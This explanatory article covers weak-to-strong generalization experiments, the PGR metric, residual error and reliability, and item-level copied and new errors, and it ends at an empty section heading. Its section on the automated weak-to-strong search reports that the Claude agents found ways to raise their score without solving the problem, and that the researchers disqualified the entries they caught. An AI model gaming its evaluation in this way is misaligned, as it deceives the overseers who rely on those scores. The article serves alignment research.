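# What partial recovery in weak-to-strong generalization experiments shows about reliability

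## What the experiments measure and what reliability asks

A capable machine learning model trained on the flawed labels of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. The name and the standard experiment come from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers finetuned large language models (trained them further on a particular task) using the answers of much smaller models, then measured how much of the large models' ability came through. Some of it nearly always did, but usually a good part did not. This partial recovery is good news about average accuracy. It is less clear what it shows about reliability, because average accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee that individual decisions are correct.

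The experiment trains the strong model on a weaker model's labels, even though correct ones are available, to simulate a situation in which nobody has correct labels. Developers now steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. That works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language companion to the paper, calls humans in that position "weak supervisors".

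The researchers had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. These experiments are cheap and quick because they need no human raters, and they work with any pair of models and any task that has known answers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a later study with the same design and the same score, in which copies of Anthropic's Claude model searched for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels.

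Two opposite outcomes were plausible in advance. Training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's labels, mistakes included, and with unlimited data it should learn to do so perfectly and perform no better than the small model. But a large pretrained model has probably already learned the task from its general training. If so, the labels only have to bring out an ability it already has. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the small model's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the large model starts with a higher prior on the truth, which can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

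Small models are an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors, and the difference probably makes the results look too optimistic. Future models trained on human writing may find human mistakes very easy to predict. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes, so they may be less prone to imitating their supervisors' mistakes than future models will be. Burns and colleagues raise this objection to their own design.

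### Three training runs and one ratio

An experiment starts with a task, a set of items with known answers, and a performance measure such as accuracy. The known answers, or *ground truth*, are the labels researchers treat as correct when they score a model, even if some are wrong.

The first run produces the *weak supervisor*. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, finetuned a small model on the ground truth of one half, and used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. Because the small model has not trained on the items it labels, its mistakes are the ones it would make on new data. These labels are "soft", meaning they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

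In the second run, a much larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, learns from the weak labels alone. In the third, another copy of the same large model learns from the ground truth. The result is the *strong ceiling*, which Burns and colleagues take as a rough measure of the large model's full knowledge of the task. The researchers then test all three models on the same items and score them against ground truth.

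The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, as it would if it imitated the supervisor perfectly. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as it would have done with correct labels. The ratio is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 1 when it does better than it would have done with correct labels.

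What a given PGR means depends on the performance measure. Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A model can rank items well and still misclassify some of them because its cut-off is in the wrong place, so a PGR in AUC cannot be converted into a number of wrong answers.

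In EleutherAI's replication, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four of the 25 datasets. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was so small that PGR became one tiny difference divided by another, and the team sensibly left those datasets out of its further results. PGR therefore stops being informative where all the models are close to perfect, which is the region that matters most for reliability.

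Computing PGR also requires the ground truth, which researchers withhold from the student and then use for scoring. For a task that no human can evaluate, they would have no ground truth to score against. EleutherAI notes that even if a model happens to generalize as its developers hoped, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a signal more trustworthy than ordinary human supervision.

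### From the recovered gap to the remaining errors

PGR measures progress from a starting point. Reliability depends on what is left over, so the ratio needs converting. When the performance measure is accuracy, each model's error rate is 1 minus its accuracy. Write $e_w$, $e_s$ and $e_c$ for the error rates of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Substituting these into the definition gives

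$$\text{PGR} = \frac{e_w - e_s}{e_w - e_c}$$

and solving for the student's error gives

$$e_s = e_c + (1 - \text{PGR}) \times (e_w - e_c).$$

The quantity on the left is the *residual error*, the student's error rate against ground truth. It is the error that the large model makes even when trained on correct labels, plus the share of the gap that the student failed to recover. Better weak-to-strong methods reduce the unrecovered share.

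Suppose the weak supervisor gets 40% of items wrong, the ceiling gets 10% wrong, and the student reaches a PGR of 0.8, which would count as a strong result. The student's error rate is then 16%, which is the ceiling's 10% plus a fifth of the 30-point gap. Even with a PGR of 1, the student would still get 10% of items wrong. Reducing its error rate to 1% would require a PGR of 1.3, so the student would have to do far better when trained on the weak supervisor's labels than the same model does when trained on correct ones.

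A better ceiling can also lower PGR even when the student's answers stay the same. If the student's error remains 16% and better training on ground truth reduces the ceiling's error from 10% to 5%, PGR drops from 0.8 to about 0.69. Burns and colleagues had to account for this in one set of experiments, where an extra phase of training for the large model improved the ceiling as well as the student. To keep the comparison fair, they measured the student against the improved ceiling.

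In a small image-recognition experiment in the same paper, the two quantities diverge in real data. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. One used the ResNet-50 architecture, and the other used ViT-B/8, which is larger and more recent. Burns and colleagues chose DINO models to meet the objection that, in their language experiments, a model's pretraining text may have included the test questions or similar ones. The DINO models had been pretrained without any classification labels. The researchers froze each model, trained only a linear classifier on top of it using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet images, and tested it on 10,000 others.

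AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. In terms of errors:

| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's error | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Strong ceiling's error | 36.3% | 25.1% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Student's residual error | 39.3% | 35.8% |
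| Wrong answers on 10,000 test images | about 3,930 | about 3,580 |

The ResNet-50 student has a higher PGR than the ViT-B/8 student but makes about 350 more mistakes. It closed 4.1 points of a 7.1-point gap, while the ViT-B/8 student closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap. PGR measures how well a training method draws out what a given model could do, so it is a reasonable choice for comparing methods on one model. But it is a poor guide to which system to trust, since ranking these two students by PGR would favor the one that is wrong more often.

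The ceiling is a strict lower limit on error for some students but not for others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for simplified students, using squared error instead of a count of wrong answers. If a student keeps whatever part of its training signal it can represent and discards the rest, its risk is the error it would make on clean labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Its risk therefore cannot fall below the clean-label error. Other linear learners can do better than they would with clean labels. Some methods deliberately shrink their predictions towards zero, and flawed labels can happen to cancel part of the bias this introduces. A PGR above 1 is therefore possible in principle, but it would be unwise to rely on errors cancelling in this way.

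Most students in published experiments have not reached the ceiling. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to decide which weak labels a student should learn from, describes a persistent gap in earlier work between weakly supervised students and models trained on ground truth. There are exceptions, such as the PGR of 0.97 that Anthropic reports for one chat dataset, but even there the ceiling model's own errors remain.

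### Reliability as a failure rate

Engineers use "reliability" more strictly than most people do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat it as the probability that a system performs correctly and without unacceptable side effects across repeated demands. They add that a claim of reliability means little until someone has specified what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, and the evidence for the claim. In their account, average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability but does not quantify reliability. For a model that makes or checks decisions, reliability is the probability of acceptable behaviour per decision under the conditions of use. People usually state it as a maximum failure rate.

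*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such limits from fields where failures kill people. One is the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with the ViT-B/8 student's 35.8%, which is the share of photographs it mislabelled. But a requirement for a model can take the same form, with a defined failure, a unit of exposure, and a number that the failures must stay below.

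Accuracy and reliability differ most obviously in how they treat the severity of errors. Accuracy counts every wrong answer the same, however harmful it is. Rabanser and colleagues keep their measure of safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Reliability also depends on how many queries a model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) focuses on the chance that at least one of $n$ queries in deployment will produce a given dangerous behaviour.

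 If each query carries the same small probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others, that chance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 decisions, a test of 10,000 items, the size of the ImageNet test above, has about a 90% chance of missing it. A million decisions in use would produce about ten such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than evaluation, so a test can miss rare failures even when its items resemble real use in every respect.

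The remaining distinction is between average-case and worst-case performance. Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that a system fails on input $x$. *Average-case* performance is the mean of $\ell(x)$ over a typical sample of inputs, and accuracy on a test set estimates it. *Worst-case* performance is the largest value of $\ell(x)$ over all the inputs the system might face. Two systems can each fail on 1% of a sample and still have very different worst cases. One might have a 1% chance of failing on every input, so its worst case is 1%. The other might always succeed on 99 of 100 equally common kinds of request and always fail on the last kind, so its worst case is 100%. Those failures are serious if the requests ask whether code is safe to run, and more serious if someone can deliberately choose what to ask.

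The average failure rate is the right measure when each decision matters little and developers can spot a bad pattern and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Total harm then follows the average, and developers can deal with rare bad inputs later. This no longer holds when the stakes are high, because a single failure could do serious harm before developers can correct it.

A failure rate under the conditions of use is an average, but the stricter the limit on it, the more meeting that limit depends on the worst cases. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million decisions, and the system always fails on one kind of input that makes up one in 100,000 uses. Those failures alone exceed the limit tenfold, even if the system makes no other errors. In a system with a 10% error rate, they would be too rare to notice. Knowing how many errors a student makes is therefore less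 useful under a stricter limit unless we also know which inputs it gets wrong.

Burns and colleagues call for "extremely high reliability" in the alignment of superhuman systems, and want it established ahead of time. Their experiments, and most of those that followed, measure how much of an average performance gap the student recovers on items whose answers the researchers already had. Can such results show how often a student trained on flawed labels will fail, and on which inputs, when nobody can check its answers?

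## Benchmark experiments and how much they recover on each task

How much of the gap a strong student recovers depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues showed this in the first experiments, in 2023, using base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. These results are still the main evidence on very wide gaps between supervisor and student because, although newer models have overtaken GPT-4, most later experiments probably used students smaller than it.

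### Naive finetuning on language, chess and reward modelling

The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, and in each the model judges whether one candidate answer is correct. They made yes and no answers equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

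Naive finetuning, which trains the student on the weak labels without correcting for their errors, worked best on these datasets. Median PGR was above 20% even when a very small model supervised one with many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students it was often above 50%. It rose with both supervisor size and student size.

In the chess task, the model reads the moves leading to a puzzle position from lichess.org and must generate the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test contained 5,000 more. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% with larger supervisors and students not much bigger than they were. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. This is discouraging because the experiments are motivated by the case where the student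 is far more capable than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also tested the large models on the chess puzzles before any finetuning. This was a demanding comparison, since the pretraining data included many games between fairly strong players (those with a chess rating of at least 1800). Some students that learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model had before finetuning. PGR does not reflect this loss, because it measures from the supervisor's score and ignores what the student could do before training. A student that outperforms its supervisor has a positive PGR even if training made it worse.

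The remaining task was reward modelling, a step in the usual training of chat assistants. People compare several responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The researchers used OpenAI's ChatGPT comparison data and measured how well the reward model predicted people's preferences, but they did not train an assistant with it.

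On reward modelling, naively finetuned students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. This was the poorest result, and it came on the task closest to how developers align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why naive finetuning does so much better on the language datasets than on reward modelling.

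### Remedies and where they fail

The confidence loss produced the largest improvement. To the ordinary penalty for departing from the weak label, it adds a second term that rewards the student for holding to its own prediction:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

The student assigns probability $f(x)$ to "yes" on item $x$, and the weak supervisor assigns $f_w(x)$. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student begins by following the weak supervisor's labels. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

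This is equivalent to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, the student gives it 90%, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The student's rounded answer is 1, so the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Naive finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3 and might change its answer, while the confidence loss pulls it down only slightly. The arithmetic is the same when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, in which case the method preserves the student's mistake. It should therefore help most where the student's confident disagreements are usually correct.

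On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4 reached roughly the performance of GPT-3.5. On many datasets the student came close to the ceiling. For smaller students, however, the method did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and on some datasets it made little difference or reduced accuracy.

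The method also uses information about how often each answer is correct. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. This adjustment had little effect in most cases but a large effect in a few. They consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it would not carry over directly to open-ended work such as writing code.

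In chess, students recovered much of a narrow gap but little of a wide one, so the researchers tried a different remedy called bootstrapping, which replaced the single large step with several small ones. The small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled a fresh set for an even larger one, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Alignment researchers had long suggested a similar approach for superhuman systems, in which people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align the next.

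Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. In preliminary trials it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. This is unsurprising, because a wider gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR on those tasks.

Generative finetuning was the most useful remedy for reward modelling. Before seeing any weak labels, the student learned to predict the next words in the text of the conversations and candidate responses. The researchers withheld the human preferences and included the responses that people had ranked worst, so in principle this step revealed nothing about which responses people preferred. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong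 Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the extra step concentrates the student on inputs relevant to the task. In the paper's theoretical model, the degree of concentration limits how accurately the weak labels can bring out the right feature.

Combining generative finetuning with stopping training at the best moment raised PGR in reward modelling to about 30–40%, comparable with some of the language and chess results. Timing matters because, when the gap between supervisor and student is wide, the student's accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it fits the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues could find the best moment only by checking against the ground truth, which they describe as cheating. They include the result to show how much a better stopping rule might help.

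The researchers also tried several standard techniques for learning from noisy labels, mostly without success. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when label accuracy was only around 60%, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%. Stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights over training and rephrasing the questions brought no clear improvement. The researchers had not tuned these methods thoroughly, so some may work better than the trials suggest.

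### What students may have learned in pretraining

These scores may be inflated by *pretraining leakage*. The models learned mostly from text written by people, which probably includes many of the test questions or similar ones. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, very likely appear in that text in some form. A student that has seen such questions may need the weak labels only to identify which familiar task to do. Nobody has written out the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a superhuman model would have to learn them in some other way. Burns and colleagues suspect that knowledge learned this way is harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic.

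The prompting experiments suggest that much of the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit without finetuning. On many of the language tasks tested, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after finetuning on correct labels. Leakage could also affect the other tasks. The chess models had been trained on records of real games, and some of the text used for generative finetuning may have come from people or stronger models. But leakage can't fully explain the results, because the image models had no such exposure and still surpassed their supervisor.

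In language models, pretraining seems to be what makes weak-to-strong generalization possible. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of pretraining, from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints outperformed their supervisors, and the paper describes this change over pretraining as a phase transition. Success also correlated with how far a model represented concepts as linear directions in its internal activations.

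These results could come from students relying on general concepts, remembered answers, or both. The difference matters for reliability because only general concepts would help with questions that nobody has answered yet.

### Replications with open models

EleutherAI tested whether the effect depended on OpenAI's models by using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which comes from a different developer. The tests included all 22 of the original language datasets. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models were not already close to perfect, so the basic finding holds for a much smaller student and for models from different families.

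The remedies did not replicate as well. The confidence loss outperformed the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical improvement was weak, with a p-value of 0.135 from a t-test and 0.079 from a rank-based test. This does not contradict the original result. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on OpenAI's graph, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, and the confidence loss had little effect at that point on the graph either.

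Other remedies did not consistently beat ordinary weak-to-strong training. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels, over two rounds. In others, EleutherAI fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the student's internal activations. It tried using the probes' predictions directly, training a student on them, and discarding the weak labels that most strongly conflicted with them, but the probes did badly on many datasets.

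EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap comes from knowledge that the ceiling model learned from the correct labels, and better elicitation would not close it.

A result from Burns and colleagues allows a more hopeful interpretation. On a subset of their language tasks, they trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations, using the correct labels. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model's activations and 78% accurate on those of a student already trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. But training the classifier required correct labels,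 so the experiment does not show how to recover this knowledge without them.

Later work on reward modelling shows that PGR can fail as a measure. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preferences from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On test data from the same source as the training data, existing methods often matched or approached the ceiling, whereas OpenAI's naive students recovered 10%. But in one case the confidence loss produced a PGR of 1,537.5%, and in another, a method in which the strong model writes rationales to help the weak one choose labels produced −1,315.4%.

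The cause is again a tiny gap between supervisor and ceiling. No student can beat a better-than-chance supervisor by more than 50 percentage points, so a PGR of 1,537.5% implies that the ceiling was at most about 3.3 points above the supervisor. The student's gain could have been very small. In another test by Le and colleagues, one of the best students beat its supervisor by only 1.48 points. Gains in points are less convenient for comparing tasks, but they remain meaningful when the gap is close to zero.

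### Students that outperform the ceiling

Some students have also reached a PGR above 100% when the gap was large enough for PGR to be informative. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested students on math problems that require a written answer. Llama 3 70B learned from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek 67B learned from DeepSeek 7B Chat. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 500 problems from MATH, a harder set.

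In the first stage of their two-stage method, the supervisor answers each training question ten times, writing out its reasoning. The share of attempts that reach the same answer measures confidence, and the student trains only on answers whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. This makes the labels more accurate but removes many of the hardest questions. Raising the threshold lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

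In the second stage, the newly trained student answers the questions that the filter discarded, and the researchers keep the answers on which it is consistent. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on these answers and the ones kept in the first stage. With one threshold, a Llama student scored 80.07% on GSM8K after the first stage and 81.50% after the second. Accuracy fell to 78.84% when the researchers added all the new answers without filtering.

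| Student and test | Naive accuracy | Naive PGR | Two-stage accuracy | Two-stage PGR | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% | 7.2% | 81.5% | 120.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% | 36.2% | 35.2% | 121.3% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% | 51.4% | 72.9% | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% | 65.9% | 21.8% | 126.8% | 78.2% |

A PGR above 100% means only that the student outscored one particular model, the ceiling, which was finetuned on the correct solutions. The two-stage students learned instead from model-written solutions that the researchers had filtered for consistency, which may be better training text for these models. If so, similar methods might also raise the ceiling model's score, and PGR would fall back below 100%.

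When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small differences in accuracy also cause large changes in PGR. On GSM8K, the Llama supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.36%. The two-stage student beat the ceiling by 1.14 points, or about 15 of the 1,319 test problems, which put its PGR about 20 points above 100%. On the 500-problem MATH test, one more correct answer raises the DeepSeek student's PGR by about 2.4 points.

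Shi and colleagues checked the DeepSeek results on 5,000 MATH problems. One student's PGR fell from 126.8% to 107.2%, and a first-stage student's fell from 119.5% to 98.5%. The table also shows the best result from several threshold settings, which tends to favour lucky runs. The improvement over naive finetuning is large enough to remain after correcting for these effects, but it is less certain that the students passed the ceiling.

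The DeepSeek student with the highest PGR in the table also has the highest error rate, getting nearly four out of five MATH problems wrong.

The gains also depended on whether the answers included written reasoning. When models gave only a final answer to GSM8K problems, the supervisor scored 14.6% and the naive student 13.6%, for a PGR of about −6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets the student check intermediate steps, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

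### An automated search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details of Anthropic's automated search for better methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models had to judge which of two chat responses people preferred, whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. To reduce leakage, the researchers chose data whose answers the models could not simply recall from pretraining.

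As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different starting idea helped considerably. Anthropic reports that agents without different starting ideas soon converged on similar approaches, though they still reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline.

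The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to maths and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method relying heavily on the strong model's judgements before finetuning, which were much worse on code than on maths. The confidence loss has a similar weakness, because it also uses the strong model's judgements to correct the supervisor and so needs them to be good.

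The same researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset about the helpfulness of chat responses. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had achieved a PGR of 0.78 in the original chat experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78.

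Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they extracted the strong model's preferences. They asked it for a one-word choice between two responses, which gave a signal too weak to correct many labels. Asking it to reason first might have worked better. A single trial of one idea is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on production models, but there is no comparable success so far.

The 0.97 also calls for some caution. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their results on the test data. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence of how well the best method works on other tasks than the score on the task for which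 the agents developed it.

### Relying on a single task

A median PGR over many tasks is a poor guide to the PGR on the particular task a developer needs a weakly supervised model for, such as judging whether code is safe to run. If the median over 22 datasets is nearly 80%, about half the datasets fall below that figure, possibly far below it. For example, five tasks with PGRs of 95%, 90%, 80%, 10% and −20% have the same median as five tasks that all score 80%.

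Readers cannot look up a particular task in the original experiments, because Burns and colleagues plotted the 22 datasets separately but, for confidentiality, replaced their names with numbers in random order. The plots show that recovery varies across datasets, but not how it varies by subject. Readers also cannot convert the median PGR into a typical error rate, because each dataset has its own supervisor and ceiling.

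Choosing a remedy for a new task is difficult for the same reason. The confidence loss worked best for language tasks, bootstrapping for chess, and generative finetuning for reward modelling. The researchers knew this because they could compare the students' answers with the ground truth, which they did many times while developing their methods. To guard against tuning too closely to the tests, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until late in the project.

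A developer without correct answers would have to guess which of these tasks the new one most resembles. A method that works well on one task can leave the student worse off on another, as the agents' second method did when it was applied to code instead of maths. The developer also couldn't calculate PGR to detect a wrong guess.

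## Item-by-item comparisons of student and supervisor errors

PGR rises when the student corrects one of its supervisor's errors and falls when the student gets wrong something the supervisor got right. A student that corrects many errors and introduces many new ones can therefore have the same PGR as a student that corrects few and introduces few. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare each student's answers with its supervisor's, item by item.

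### Copied errors and new errors

On a yes-or-no task, a student can make two kinds of errors. A *copied error* is an item on which the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. A *new error* is an item that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. The supervisor's mistake may not be the cause of a copied error, since a student may get a hard item wrong whatever label it trained on.

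Write $g_+$ for the student's agreement with the supervisor on items the supervisor gets right, and $g_-$ for its agreement on items the supervisor gets wrong. The student's residual error is then

$$e_s = e_w \, g_- + (1 - e_w)(1 - g_+).$$

The first term is the share of copied errors and the second is the share of new ones.

In an invented example, the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student agrees with it on 92% of the items the supervisor gets right and 55% of those the supervisor gets wrong. The student therefore keeps the supervisor's correct answers on 64.4% of all items and corrects its errors on another 13.5%, which makes the student 77.9% accurate. The student copies the supervisor's errors on 16.5% of all items and makes new errors on 5.6%. If the ceiling is 90% accurate, PGR is 39.5%.

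A second invented student, with the same supervisor and the same ceiling, reaches the same accuracy in a different way:

| Invented example | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 92% | 83% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 55% | 34% |
| Supervisor's errors corrected | 13.5% of items | 19.8% of items |
| Copied errors | 16.5% of items | 10.2% of items |
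| New errors | 5.6% of items | 11.9% of items |
| Accuracy | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| PGR | 39.5% | 39.5% |

If an expert reviewed every item on which student and supervisor disagree, and always found the right answer, the review would remove all the new errors and none of the copied ones. Student A would still be wrong on 16.5% of items and Student B on 10.2%, but the expert would have to review only 19.1% of Student A's answers and 31.7% of Student B's. Copied errors are more worrying when the supervisor is the only check on the student, because no disagreement reveals them. New errors matter too, because on those items people would have done better to keep the supervisor's answer.

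On yes-or-no tasks, three averages are enough to work out the split. Every disagreement is an error by exactly one of the two models, and every copied error is an error by both. If $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree, then

$$\text{copied errors} = \frac{e_w + e_s - d}{2}.$$

For Student A, that is half of (30 + 22.1 − 19.1), or 16.5% of items. Researchers could therefore report the split by publishing the agreement rate alongside the two accuracies. Few weak-to-strong papers from 2025 or 2026 do so, and even fewer publish a full breakdown by item.

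Tasks with many possible answers allow a third outcome. When a chess supervisor picks a wrong move, the student may find the best move, repeat the wrong one, or pick a different wrong one. A student that repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and the formula above fails because both models can be wrong when they disagree.

The frequency of the third outcome depends on whether models choose some wrong answers more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of language models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The test involved no weak-to-strong training, so these shared answers did not come from one model learning another's labels. Having several wrong options may therefore do little to separate a student's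 errors from its supervisor's.

### How closely students follow their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement on all three of their tasks. With naive finetuning, agreement was high at every model size and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When it is higher, the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors, because matching every correct label would only bring agreement up to the supervisor's accuracy. In the invented example, student A agrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 80.9% of items, so copied errors must make up at least 10.9% of items. The true figure is higher because the student also departs from some correct labels.

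Larger students agreed less with the same supervisor, and the trend was strongest on the items that the supervisor got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues because a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels, the training rewarded it for doing so, and they did not stop the training early. They suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions, had found a similar difficulty. The theory in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) is consistent with this explanation, since in it students improve on their teachers when they cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors.

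Larger students may copy fewer supervisor errors simply because larger models know more. On a yes-or-no task, a student that does not repeat a wrong answer is right, so copying fewer errors is the same measurement as correcting more of them. Larger models would probably get more of those items right under any reasonable training. The trend is good for accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that large models resist imitation as such. It may also fail to carry over to human supervisors, whose mistakes may be easier for future models to predict.

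The confidence loss considerably reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly on items that the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of its most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which means that the student matched the true answers more often than the labels it was trained on. On a yes-or-no task, this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's errors. Student B meets this condition because it repeats 34% of them, while Student A repeats 55% and does not.

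A student can disagree with its supervisor's correct labels as well as its wrong ones, so lower agreement does not by itself make the student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students agreed with the supervisor less, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

Agreement also fell with student size in reward modelling and in chess. The chess result is harder to interpret because, with the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed as students grew. Some of the lost agreement may therefore have come from students replacing one wrong move with another.

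### Overfitting before the first pass is over

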